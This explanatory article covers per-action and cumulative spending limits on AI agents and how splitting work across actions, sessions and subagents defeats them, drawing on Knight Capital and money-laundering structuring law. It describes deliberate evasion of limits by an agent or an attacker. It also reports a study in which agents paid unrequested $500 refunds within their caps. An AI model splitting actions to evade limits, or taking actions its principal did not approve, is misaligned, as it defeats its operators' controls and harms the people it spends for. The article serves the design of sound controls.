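# Per-action and cumulative limits on AI agents, and how splitting work defeats them

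## Limits on single actions and limits on totals

A per-action limit caps each action an AI agent takes on someone's behalf, such as $500 per purchase. A cumulative limit caps the total across many actions, such as $2,000 of purchases a day. An agent can often do in several small actions what a per-action limit would block as one. This is called splitting, whether it is deliberate or accidental. The decomposition problem is the difficulty of limiting a total when an agent can split its work. The problem is older than AI, and in money-laundering law, splitting transactions to avoid a reporting threshold is called structuring.

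### Agents, tool calls, sessions and subagents

*CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes AI agent systems as able to plan and take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. In practice, an agent is usually a language model with ordinary software around it. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal.

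The model cannot buy or delete anything by itself. In a tool call, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model produces a structured request, other code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. A purchasing agent's request might name an item, a seller and a price, and the code that receives it would place the order. That code is the natural place for a limit because it can refuse the request. An instruction in the model's prompt to stay within budget is much weaker. As Peng (2026) points out in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, such an instruction does not stop the agent from overspending.

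A session is one run of an agent. It has its own context (the instructions, messages and results that the model works from) and often its own counters. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent in Claude Code, a coding agent, has its own context, tool access and permissions, and returns only a summary to the agent that started it. The main agent may therefore have no record of the separate actions behind that summary. Claude Code's subagents all belong to one session, but a user can run many independent sessions in parallel.

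### Three limits and the records they need

A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take in a given time, and falls between a per-action limit and a cumulative limit. The three differ most in the information the software needs before it can allow or refuse an action.

| Limit | Example | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action limit | $500 per purchase | The request alone |
| Rate limit | 30 purchases an hour for each subagent | A count of that subagent's recent purchases |
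| Cumulative limit | $2,000 of purchases a day for the company | A record of everything already spent for the company that day |

Peng compares two rules for the same money transfer. One denies the transfer if its amount exceeds 10 credits, which software can check using only the request. The other denies the transfer if the team's spending over the past 24 hours, plus the new amount, exceeds the team's budget. To apply the second rule, the software also needs the team's recent spending, which changes with every transfer anyone on the team makes.

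Under a cumulative limit, an action's charge is the amount it takes from the limit. The running total is the stored sum of charges that the software checks the next action against. The window is how long a charge counts before it expires or the total resets. A rate limit also has a window and a running total, but every action carries the same charge, so thirty purchases of $5 use up as much of it as thirty purchases of $500.

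Commercial products often offer both kinds of cap. Businesses that issue payment cards through Stripe can limit spending per authorisation, per week or per month, according to Stripe's documentation, *Issuing spending controls*. If a business sets no spending limit on a new card, the default is $500 a day. Each authorisation also has a fixed ceiling of $10,000.

A setting's name does not reliably show whether it limits single actions or totals. *AIP* (2026) describes a protocol that agents use to prove what another agent has delegated to them. Each of its tokens, the digital credentials that agents present, has a "budget" field. An agent that passes on a budget of 50 states that the recipient may spend up to 50 cents on the task. The software that verifies the token checks that the number is not negative but does not track spending. The actual cost is recorded for later audit, and the protocol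 leaves enforcing the total to whatever system runs the agents.

### What a per-action limit does well

A per-action limit caps the damage from a single mistake. If an agent misreads a quantity and tries to order a hundred monitors instead of one, a $500 limit stops the order, whether the cause was a model error, a bad web page or a malicious instruction.

A per-action limit needs no memory of earlier actions. Many servers can apply the same cap at once without sharing a database, and simultaneous requests cannot interfere with each other because each is checked independently. This makes a per-action limit easier to run and harder to break than a cumulative one.

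The third use is to pick out large actions for a person to approve. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking who may authorise what, describes a fictional company where an employee, Jane, gives an agent limits of $5,000 and $25,000. The agent handles a routine $3,800 invoice from an established vendor on its own authority, but a $50,000 proposal for a new vendor goes to Jane. Her approval covers only that transaction and does not change the agent's standing limits. A size threshold directs reviewers' limited time to the actions where a single error would do the most damage.

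### Why it cannot bound a total

Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Compositional Policy Violations*. An agent that buys office supplies may spend up to $100 on a purchase without approval, and its company allows $250 a day. The agent makes three purchases of $90. Each is within the $100 cap, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit.

If the three requests are identical, a check that depends only on the request must give all three the same answer, so it cannot allow the first and refuse the third. Better software does not help, because the third request does not contain the fact that makes the purchase a violation. Kurady and colleagues draw the same conclusion about any monitor that examines one step at a time, however accurate it is. Their example is invented, but the argument is logical and does not depend on how often such cases occur. It also applies when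 the agent is honest and all three purchases are sensible.

How far can the total run? If a per-action limit is the only cap on money, the worst case is a product of four numbers:

worst case = c × r × k × T

Here c is the cap per action, r is the number of actions each agent can take in an hour, k is the number of agents working in parallel, and T is the number of hours they run.

The running example from here on is a company that caps its purchasing agent at $500 per purchase. The agent has four subagents, each of which can make 30 purchases an hour. The company's managers intend to spend at most $2,000 a day, but no software enforces that limit. One $500 purchase by each subagent would reach it. Over 24 hours, the four subagents can make 2,880 purchases, which at $500 each total $1,440,000, or 720 times the intended limit, without any purchase exceeding the cap.

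The subagents would overspend even at a more realistic rate than buying at the maximum price all day and night. If they work at a tenth of the permitted pace and spend an average of $60 per purchase, they still spend $17,280 in a day, more than eight times the intended amount.

The formula also shows that tightening the limits on single actions blocks ordinary work long before it protects the total. To bring the worst case down to $2,000 by lowering c alone, the company would have to set the cap at about 69 cents. If it lowered the rate instead and kept the cap at $500, each subagent could buy only once a day. The company would then be unable to buy thirty $40 items, although they cost only $1,200 together.

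A per-action limit bounds the total if something else fixes r, k and T, but the bound is very loose and gets looser with each agent the company adds. If an agent can start any number of subagents, k has no upper limit, so the worst-case total has none either.

Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, measured this growth in a simulation. Fifty purchasing agents at one company could each place orders of up to $50,000, subject to a rate limit per agent. The company tolerated $250,000 of exposure over a trading day, where exposure is the purchase value it could not recover. On average, this was a quarter of a purchase's value. Midway through each run, a shared trigger such as a supplier's price alert made every agent a hundred times more likely to propose a purchase for 50 of the 1,000 time steps. The per-agent checks approved every purchase, and exposure exceeded the company's tolerance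 in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerated amount. The same checks were enough with ten agents, but exposure averaged 9.7 times the tolerance with two hundred agents and 48 times with a thousand.

The multiples depend on the burst and the prices that Mohammadi chose, and a real company would get different ones. The direction matches the formula, in which the tolerance stays fixed while k grows. The checks' success at ten agents should worry an operator, because a company that tested its limits on a small fleet and then expanded could exceed its tolerance without changing a rule or seeing a check fail. A shared budget, which the simulated software consulted before each purchase, kept exposure within the tolerance in every run at fifty agents.

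### The routes by which work divides

An agent can divide work over time. A subagent that spends $500 every two minutes passes $2,000 on its fifth purchase, eight minutes after the first. It might also buy an $1,800 computer as four components. *SoK* (2026), a survey of payments between agents on blockchains, notes that rules on individual transactions ignore past spending, so a series of valid payments can exceed the intended amount through repetition, fragmentation or timing.

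Work can also span several sessions. If the software keeps a separate counter for each session, an employee who opens three sessions gets three allowances, even without trying to evade the limit. The same problem arises within one session when each subagent has its own counter. One principal can also act through several accounts, cards or access keys, and software that treats each one as a separate customer won't add their spending together.

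An agent can combine these routes. A cumulative limit that covers all four subagents in one session still fails if the agent can open a second session, and a limit that covers every session on an account still fails if the company has two accounts.

### What a limit on the total has to settle

Building a cumulative limit involves four decisions. Only one of them, the choice of unit, also arises for a per-action limit, and only in part.

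The builder of a cumulative limit must decide what to add up. Dollars work for purchases, but emails and deletions have no price, and even two purchases at the same price can carry different risks. Mohammadi contrasts a cancelled draft order, a completed order and a signed long-term contract, which leave a company with very different losses.

An aggregation rule determines whose actions are added together and counted as one. Stripe applies a cardholder's limits across all of that person's cards, so getting a second card doesn't raise the limits. Anthropic likewise counts requests from Claude Code's subagents toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. In the running example, the rule has to cover at least the four subagents, and probably every other session that spends the company's money.

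The period also needs a definition. "A day" can mean a calendar day, as in Stripe's date-based intervals, which start at midnight UTC, or the past 24 hours, as in Peng's budget rule. Purchases on either side of midnight fall on different calendar days but can fall within the same 24 hours. A token bucket, an allowance that refills steadily, differs from both.

A cumulative limit also depends on when the software records each action. *Provable Authority* describes a case in which two proposals of $4,000 arrive at the same moment, while $5,000 of the agent's monthly allowance remains. Each fits within the $5,000 on its own, so if the software checks both before recording either, it approves $8,000 and overshoots the monthly limit by $3,000.

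### A current product: Cashfree Wallet

Cashfree, an Indian payments company, launched a wallet for AI agents on 24 November 2026. *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users* (Kawale, 2026) reports that users load money into a prepaid balance and link it to an agent they already use. The agent pays from the balance and never receives the user's card or bank details. For now it can only pay bills. The Paypers reports that, for each task, the user approves in advance how much the agent can spend, how many payments it can make and how long the permission lasts. The user gets an alert for every payment and can withdraw access at any time.

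Suppose a user authorises an agent to pay an electricity bill, with a budget of 3,000 rupees, a limit of one payment and an expiry of one week. The budget and the count are both cumulative limits, and the expiry caps T. The count guards against a common error, since an agent that tries to pay the same bill twice has already used its only payment. If the user had allowed two payments, the agent could pay a 1,400-rupee bill twice without exceeding the count or the budget. Asked about unintended and duplicate payments in CIOL's *Cashfree Launches Wallet for AI Payments* (2026), Cashfree co-founder Reeju Datta said that the wallet's balance, the user's budgets and rules, and the restriction to verified billers and merchants all limit what an agent can pay.

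Of these limits, only the balance applies across tasks. A user who approves five tasks at 3,000 rupees each may not realize they have allowed 15,000 rupees in total, but if the wallet holds 8,000, the agent can spend only 8,000. A prepaid balance is therefore a cumulative limit with no time window. Every past charge counts against it, and the allowance grows only when the user adds money. It works as long as the user adds money deliberately. If they refill the wallet whenever it runs low, each balance limits spending only until the next refill, and the total is no longer limited.

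## How splitting gets past per-action limits

An agent's actions can get past a per-action limit for four reasons. Some work naturally comes in small pieces. A fault can make software repeat a completed action. An agent blocked from taking a large action can take a smaller one within the limit instead. An agent, or a person directing it, can also split an action on purpose. In all four cases, every action in the log is under the limit, but the remedies differ.

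| Cause | Example at the company with the $500 cap | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Work that comes in small pieces | A subagent buys thirty $40 items for thirty desks | A cumulative limit that leaves room for the normal workload |
| A fault | A confirmation gets lost and a subagent keeps reordering the same $400 chair | A check for duplicates and a comparison of purchases with the original request |
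| Settling for a smaller action | An employee asks for a $1,200 laptop and the agent buys a $500 one | A rule that ties the purchase to what someone requested or approved |
| Deliberate evasion | An agent buys a $1,200 server as three parts to avoid the cap | An aggregation rule that counts related purchases as one |

A cumulative limit caps the damage in all four cases, but it fully solves the problem only for work that comes in small pieces. If the company enforced its intended limit of $2,000 a day, the subagent with the lost confirmation would still buy five chairs before the limit stopped it, and a single unwanted $500 laptop would be well below the limit.

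### Work that comes in small pieces

Many of the things agents buy cost very little. The x402 protocol attaches a payment to a web request, so an agent can pay for one use of an API (a service that other software can call) without opening an account. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, expects that an agent might use it to try dozens or hundreds of services, some for a few cents each, to find the best one for a task (Papper, *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*). At 5 cents a call, 20,000 calls cost $1,000, and a cap of $1 per payment would not stop any of them. The agent doesn't need to split the work to stay under the cap, because the sellers already charge for each call.

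Cloudflare plans two kinds of wallet for these payments. Both will hold stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. A person will fund an Account Wallet and create Virtual Wallets for agents, each with up to three controls: an allowance, a list of approved merchants and a maximum transaction size. According to *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402*, an article on the software news site InfoQ, each control checks the current payment against a fixed limit without relating it to other payments.

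The allowance is a cumulative limit, not a per-action one, because, as InfoQ notes, it is a running total. The owner cannot use the three controls to set rules about order or repetition. InfoQ's examples of such rules include banning payments to two vendors for the same thing within an hour and requiring approval before the first purchase from a new merchant. With a $100 allowance, an agent could buy the same $9 dataset from eleven approved sellers without breaking any of the three limits. InfoQ adds that Cloudflare had not published how the allowance works when an agent makes several payments at once.

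Cloudflare's documentation, last updated on 19 August 2026, leaves that question open. It repeats that the account owner's limit caps what a Virtual Wallet can spend, but gives no rule for simultaneous payments and does not define the period an allowance covers. Papper's announcement gives the example of a $100 weekly budget per employee. Twenty employees could then spend $2,000 a week in total, and the company would depend on the Account Wallet's balance to cap that total. When the documentation was last updated, customers could reserve a name for a future wallet but could not send, receive or hold funds. InfoQ's criticism therefore applies to an announced design that customers could not yet test.

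Cloudflare's *Introducing Spend Management* (2026) announced opt-in cumulative spending caps in November for Workers and Durable Objects, two services on which customers run software. These caps limit a customer's Cloudflare bill, not what an agent pays other merchants.

Cloudflare also has a toolkit for building agents that can make x402 payments. The example code in its *Pay from Agents SDK* includes a confirmation function that lets a person approve each payment. If the developer sets that function to null, the agent pays automatically. Human approval of each payment is still a per-action check, and the approver has to track the total unless the developer writes code to do it.

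Other wallet providers offer cumulative limits as well as caps on single payments. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* combines a cap per transaction with an hourly or daily limit on total spending, regardless of how many calls the agent makes. Fireblocks enforces both on its own systems, outside the agent's code. It also warns customers not to treat a wallet's balance as a spending limit, since a funded wallet pays whatever the merchant quotes unless a rule forbids it. Without such a rule, the agent can spend up to the entire balance. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, applies a default limit of 100 USDC a month to agent wallets whose owners haven't set their own transfer limit.

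### A fault that disabled the count: Knight Capital

One costly fault occurred in stock trading and involved no AI. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains what went wrong. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

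SMARS, the Knight system that routed orders, split them as part of its normal job. It received a "parent" order from elsewhere in Knight's systems and sent one or more "child" orders to exchanges and other trading venues, depending on how many shares were available. For example, it might send five child orders for 200 shares each to buy 1,000 shares for a customer. Splitting is harmless as long as something adds up the trades and stops the router when they reach the size of the parent order.

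Knight's order router had an old routine called Power Peg, which used a cumulative quantity function to count the shares already traded for a parent order. The routine stopped sending child orders once the count reached the full amount. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. If anything started Power Peg again, it would keep sending child orders even after the parent order was filled.

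Seven years later, Knight updated SMARS for a new retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. On 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. It sent child orders continuously, regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but SMARS never received that information.

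The router turned 212 small customer orders into about 4 million completed trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it did not own. It lost over $460 million on these positions.

The executions averaged about 100 shares each, an ordinary size for a trade, so a cap on the size of each child order could have let nearly all of them through. But the trading totaled almost 1.9 million shares for each of the 212 parent orders. The SEC faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. Such a comparison could have exposed the error early.

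Knight had other limits. One kept an order's price within 9.5 per cent of the best market price, but it did not apply to these 212 orders, which Knight had received before the market opened. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions collected. That limit was not connected to the software that sent orders, and Knight's unwanted positions grew to more than 3,000 times that limit.

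Knight's staff could not make up for the missing connection. The firm's main monitoring tool displayed positions only after trades were made. It had no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so employees had to know them already to notice a breach. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the orders continued while technicians looked for the cause. In one attempted fix, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

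An AI agent can lose count in a similar way. Suppose a subagent orders a $400 chair and the seller accepts, but the confirmation never arrives. The subagent treats the task as unfinished and orders again. At 30 purchases an hour, it could spend $12,000 an hour on chairs without any order exceeding the $500 cap. The software that places the orders could stop this by checking whether the company had asked for more than one chair.

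### Per-order and aggregate checks in the market access rule

The SEC charged Knight under the market access rule, 15c3-5, which it had adopted in November 2010. The rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), applies to brokers with access to trading on an exchange or a similar system. Their software must reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold "in the aggregate for each customer and the broker or dealer". To prevent erroneous orders, it must also reject those that exceed appropriate price or size limits or appear to be duplicates. The broker can apply the price and size limits order by order or over a short period.

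These checks catch different errors. If a trader types a million shares instead of a thousand, the order might fit within the firm's capital but fail a size check. Four million trades of 100 shares could each pass the size check but together exceed the firm's capital. A check for duplicates can stop a runaway program sooner than either, because it can trigger before the trades use up the firm's capital.

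The SEC found that Knight had broken both parts of the rule. Knight had not linked a firm-wide capital threshold to order entry, and it lacked adequate controls just before SMARS sent orders to the market. It had several earlier controls, but they applied only to the parent orders because the splitting happened inside SMARS. A company makes the same mistake if it checks the task it gives its main agent but not the purchases its subagents make.

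Where the check happened also mattered in a proposal by Nasdaq. Markets Media reports that Nasdaq wanted a third-party system to turn certain orders into child orders that would fall outside the market access rule's controls. Nasdaq promised substantial controls of its own, but the SEC rejected the proposal because Nasdaq had not described them in enough detail.

The rule lets each broker choose its own thresholds. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that this choice requires reasonable business judgement. A broker should be ready to explain why it chose a threshold and how the threshold limits its exposure. If it uses separate control systems for different exchanges, it must also coordinate them. Otherwise, a broker with a $10 million threshold on each of five exchanges could reach $50 million without exceeding any single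 threshold.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### An agent that settles for what the limit allows

A limit can also influence which action an agent chooses. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) gave customer-service agents a request for an immediate $1,200 refund. The agents' role allowed refunds of up to $500 per call. The correct response was to refund nothing and refer the request to someone with more authority.

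Six language models each attempted the task ten times using Skilder, a system that gives an agent its tools one role at a time and checks each call outside the model. The researchers work for the company that sells Skilder. They tested a simulation of its checks with invented customer data, rather than the live product.

The cap held in all 60 runs, but this was a light test because the agents tried to exceed it only once. In nine runs, seven with Qwen 3.5 and two with Ministral 3, the agent paid a $500 refund that nobody had requested. In three more, the agent paid nothing but failed to refer the request properly. The other 48 runs were correct.

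Since the software blocked only one attempt, at least eight of the nine partial refunds did not follow a refusal. The role's instructions state its limits, so the agents probably knew the maximum and chose it. The same thing happened in six of 60 runs of a comparison setup with no software-enforced ceiling, where a support agent paid an unrequested $500. Four of those six runs used Claude Opus 4.7, one of the more capable models in the test.

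These refunds were unwanted actions within the limit, not completed splits. Refunding the full $1,200 in pieces would have taken at least three calls, such as $500, $500 and $200. A cap on single calls would have allowed all three, but the agents in these nine runs stopped after one payment. The cap still limited the size of each mistake. When the models had direct access to the refund tool, with no limit and no specialised role, they issued a refund in 54 of 60 runs.

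A cumulative limit would not have prevented the $500 refunds, since a support team's daily total has to allow many refunds of that size. The problem was that the customer had not agreed to take $500 instead of $1,200. Stettler and colleagues suggest that the software require a record of the customer's acceptance or a manager's authorisation.

Another scenario tested a related company policy, which required the agent to open a ticket, offer a 30-day extension and then offer a service credit before issuing a refund. With instructions alone, agents using Skilder issued a refund too early in five of 30 runs. When software enforced the sequence, none did. However, enforcement did not improve overall success, which was 24 of 30 runs, compared with 25 with instructions alone. The software blocked refund attempts in 12 runs, and the agent went on to complete a valid refund in only eight of those.

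Company purchasing has the same problem, because permission to buy depends on more than the amount. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) gives the example of a company that approves a renewal with a named supplier. If the agent finds a cheaper quote from another seller, buying from that seller would be within the card's limit, but the approval wouldn't cover it.

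### Deliberate evasion

In deliberate evasion, someone who knows about a limit divides an action to stay under it, as officials sometimes split purchases to avoid competitive bidding. With an AI agent, this might be an employee who writes the instructions, an attacker who has taken control of the agent, or the agent itself.

Neither Knight Capital nor the refund test shows an agent evading a limit on its own. To show that, an investigator would need evidence that the agent had information about the limit, that its task called for an action above it, and that it achieved the same result through several smaller actions without being told to split them. Knight's router sent many small orders because of a fault, not to avoid a limit. The agents in the refund test had a limit and a request that exceeded it, but they did not go on to pay the rest. The two cases therefore don't show how often agents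 split a barred action unprompted.

A cumulative limit counts every payment, so a company can use one to limit the damage from evasion without proving intent. Solana's *Wallet policies*, documentation for wallets on the Solana blockchain, recommends a cap per transaction to catch obvious mistakes and a daily cap in case an attacker submits many small transfers. The daily cap applies to each token separately, though, so if a wallet holds two dollar stablecoins with a daily cap of $2,000 on each, an attacker could send $4,000 in a day.

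## How money-laundering law treats split transactions

Under US law, a bank must report cash transactions above $10,000. A person can split a large sum of cash as easily as an agent can split a purchase, so an aggregation rule makes the bank add certain transactions together before comparing the total with that figure. Splitting cash to avoid the report is also an offence, called structuring, which covers many of the splits that the aggregation rule misses.

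### The currency report and the aggregation rule

A bank sends its currency transaction reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. A report doesn't mean that the customer did anything wrong. The bank accepts or pays out the cash as usual and has 15 days to file. The requirement covers only cash, so a cheque for $50,000 needs no currency report.

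The aggregation rule, 31 CFR 1010.313, requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and they total more than $10,000 in one business day, according to *Aggregation* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Cash in and cash out are totaled separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day does not exceed $10,000 in either direction. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution. The 2013 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations specifies that deposits made at night, on a weekend or on a holiday count as received on the next business day.

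Suppose a caterer has $24,000 in cash, all of it from customers who paid for weddings. She can deposit it in several ways.

| How the caterer deposits the $24,000 | Must a bank file a currency report? |
|---|---|
| All at once on Monday | Yes |
| $8,000 at each of three branches of one bank on Monday | Yes, if the bank knows that one person made the deposits |
| $8,000 herself and $8,000 through each of two employees, at one bank on Monday | Yes, if the bank knows that the employees are acting for her |
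| $8,000 in the night safe on Saturday, $8,000 there on Sunday and $8,000 at the counter on Monday | Yes, if the bank knows that the deposits are hers, because all three count as Monday's |
| $8,000 at one bank on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday | No, because each day has its own total |
| $8,000 at each of three banks on Monday | No, because each bank adds up only its own transactions |

Under the knowledge condition, a bank is not at fault for filing nothing when three strangers have secretly agreed to deposit someone else's money, because the teller has no way to connect them. But a bank or casino cannot avoid the duty to file by leaving what it knows in separate places. For casinos, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* provides that a casino has the knowledge if any employee has it in the course of their work, including from examining the casino's books, records and logs.

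The phrase "by or on behalf of" covers both the person at the counter and the money's owner. An assistant who deposits $6,000 for each of two unrelated shops has made $12,000 of deposits, though neither shop has passed $10,000. Companies with a common owner are harder to classify. Under FinCEN's guidance, a bank presumes that separately incorporated businesses are separate persons unless it knows that they don't operate independently. The guidance supplements a ruling about someone who owned three companies, each with its own tax number and account, and regularly used one company's account to pay the others' expenses.

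Even a bank that applies the rule perfectly can miss large sums. A customer can deposit $10,000 in cash per business day at each bank without triggering a currency report, because banks must report only daily totals above that amount. Using three banks, the customer can deposit $150,000 in a five-day week. The total grows with the number of banks and days, just as an agent's spending under a per-action limit grows with the number of subagents and hours.

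### The offence of structuring

Congress made structuring a crime in 1986, under 31 USC 5324 (*Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). Among other things, the section forbids causing or trying to cause, "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirements, a bank to fail to file a required report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to FindLaw's copy of the section, or ten if the offender is also breaking another US law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

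The offence has no minimum amount, and the transactions can be any length of time apart. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that a person can structure with one transaction or many, at one bank or several, on one day or several. The total need not pass $10,000 at any single bank on any single day. The caterer's deposits at three banks, or on three days, could therefore be a crime even though no bank had to file a currency report. Her deposits at three branches could also be a crime, even if the bank adds them up and reports them, because an attempt counts.

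Whether split deposits are a crime depends on the depositor's purpose. Someone who deposits $8,000 a day because that is what she takes in commits no offence. She does commit one if she knows that the bank reports cash above $10,000 and divides her money to prevent the report, even if the money is legal and she owes no tax on it.

In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered whether a defendant must also know that structuring is illegal. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed $160,000 to a casino in Reno, Nevada, and arrived with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report a cash payment above $10,000 but could take a cashier's cheque without a report. It lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to local banks, which told him they also had to report large cash transactions. Ratzlaf then paid the casino with cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each, every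 one bought from a different bank, so no bank had two of his transactions to add together.

A jury convicted Ratzlaf, and the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. At the time, the statute punished only people who violated the ban "willfully". Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, held that prosecutors had to prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful, not only that he knew about the reports and meant to avoid them. She argued that people may avoid a report for reasons that are not obviously wicked, such as fearing that it would make a burglary more likely or wanting to hide their wealth from a former spouse. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, arguing that ignorance of the law is ordinarily no defence and that Congress had not made an exception here.

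Congress sided with the dissent in September of the same year. The Riegle Community Development and Regulatory Improvement Act gave the structuring section its own criminal penalty without the word "willfully". Prosecutors must now prove that the defendant knew of the bank's reporting duty and split the cash to evade it, but not that the defendant knew this was a crime.

Ginsburg's depositor who fears burglars would therefore be guilty today if she split her cash to keep the bank from reporting it. A shopkeeper whose insurance covers at most $10,000 of cash on the premises might go to the bank whenever the till approaches that amount. His bank statements could look identical to hers, but he would not be guilty, because he is not trying to prevent a report.

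### Seizures based on the pattern of deposits

Identical bank statements mattered more in civil forfeiture than in criminal trials, where prosecutors had to prove purpose to a jury. Civil forfeiture lets the government take property that it links to an offence without charging or convicting the owner. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used this power to seize bank accounts whose deposits looked structured.

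In 2017 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the IRS's watchdog, reviewed the practice in *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds and Compromised the Rights of Some Individuals and Businesses*. It examined a sample of 278 structuring investigations from the 2012 to 2014 fiscal years and found that the money came from legal sources in 91 per cent of the cases. The owners included jewellers, restaurateurs, scrap metal dealers and petrol station operators.

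The 91 per cent figure measures where the money came from, not how many owners were innocent of structuring, since a person can structure legally earned cash. Some of these owners may have known about the report and avoided it on purpose. The reviewers' account of the procedure is more damaging, because investigators generally seized the money before asking owners why their deposits were small. Some owners gave reasonable explanations that investigators didn't follow up. People therefore lost money although nobody had shown that they had the purpose the offence requires, and a business that loses its bank account may be unable to pay its staff or suppliers while it contests the case.

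In 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in exceptional circumstances. Congress put a stricter rule into law with the Taxpayer First Act of 2019, which lets the IRS seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal some other crime. The IRS must make a good-faith effort to notify the people with an interest in the property within 30 days, and an owner who asks for a court hearing is entitled to one within a further 30 days. The act did not change the offence itself, so a person who structures legally earned cash can still go to prison.

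### Deposits near the threshold

Banks must also file a suspicious activity report on transactions totaling $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer designed them to evade a currency report. A cautious bank might report every customer who deposits $9,500, since it could be penalized for missing a report and loses little by filing a needless one.

On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators wrote that transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a bank to file a suspicious activity report. The bank needs some further reason to think that the customer is evading the currency report. It also does not have to document a decision not to file. The guidance did not change the law, and banks must still run programmes designed to detect structuring. The guidance separates noticing a pattern from concluding that someone had a purpose,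 two tasks that the IRS had merged.

The $10,000 threshold did not change in 2026, though officials were considering an increase. In July, FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, said that the Treasury might raise it but had not included an increase in a related rule proposal (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a congressional committee on 15 September that he was working on increases that would also give banks credit for how long they had known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*). A FinCEN proposal of 17 November dealt only with identifying the owners of corporate customers and would not change the reporting duties (WilmerHale, 2026, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection*).

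For some businesses near the Mexican border, the reporting threshold is temporarily much lower. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026) describes an order in force from 3 September 2026 to 1 March 2027. It requires money services businesses, such as currency exchanges and cheque cashers, to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more in parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico. Customers can still split transactions to stay below $1,000, and FinCEN encourages the businesses to report those who appear to be doing so.

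### Linked transactions in the European Union

EU law groups transactions more broadly. Regulation 2024/1624 defines linked transactions as two or more with "identical or similar origin, destination and purpose, or other relevant characteristics" over a specific period. The threshold also has a different consequence, which is that a business covered by the regulation must carry out customer due diligence, including identifying the customer and verifying that identity. The threshold is €10,000, with lower figures for some activities, such as €1,000 for most transfers of funds and €2,000 for gambling.

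These thresholds matter mainly for one-off customers, because a business must carry out due diligence on any customer with whom it has a continuing relationship, whatever the amounts. Treating linked transactions as one prevents a one-off customer from avoiding identification by splitting a payment.

The definition does not define "similar" or "a specific period", and the regulation directs the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) to draft criteria for applying it. AMLA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on criteria for business relationships* (2026), published for consultation in February, differs from the US aggregation rule on almost every point.

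| | US aggregation rule | AMLA's February 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whose transactions | Those by or on behalf of the same person | Those sent or received by the same person, and those of relatives, business partners or customers acting together |
| Over what period | One business day | A short period suited to the business, or a rolling month for currency exchange, money remittance and some crypto services |
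| At which locations | All domestic branches of one bank | All of a business's establishments and its network of agents or distributors |
| What the business must know | That the transactions belong to the same person | For many of the criteria, only information that it has or ought to have |
| What follows above the threshold | A report to FinCEN | Due diligence on the customer |

The draft also covers the use of the same digital infrastructure, such as an internet address or device, and payments for the same purchase. Instalments would meet the last criterion, as would two payments with the same invoice, booking or order number. Software can check these facts without guessing anyone's motives.

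A traveller might go to the same currency office on the 1st, 10th and 20th of March and exchange €4,000 each time. No daily total would exceed €4,000, but a rolling month would include all three exchanges, so the office would have to consider whether they were linked transactions totalling €12,000. Under the draft's second test for such offices, three or more transactions in a rolling 12 months point toward a continuing relationship, which would require due diligence even if each exchange were for €50.

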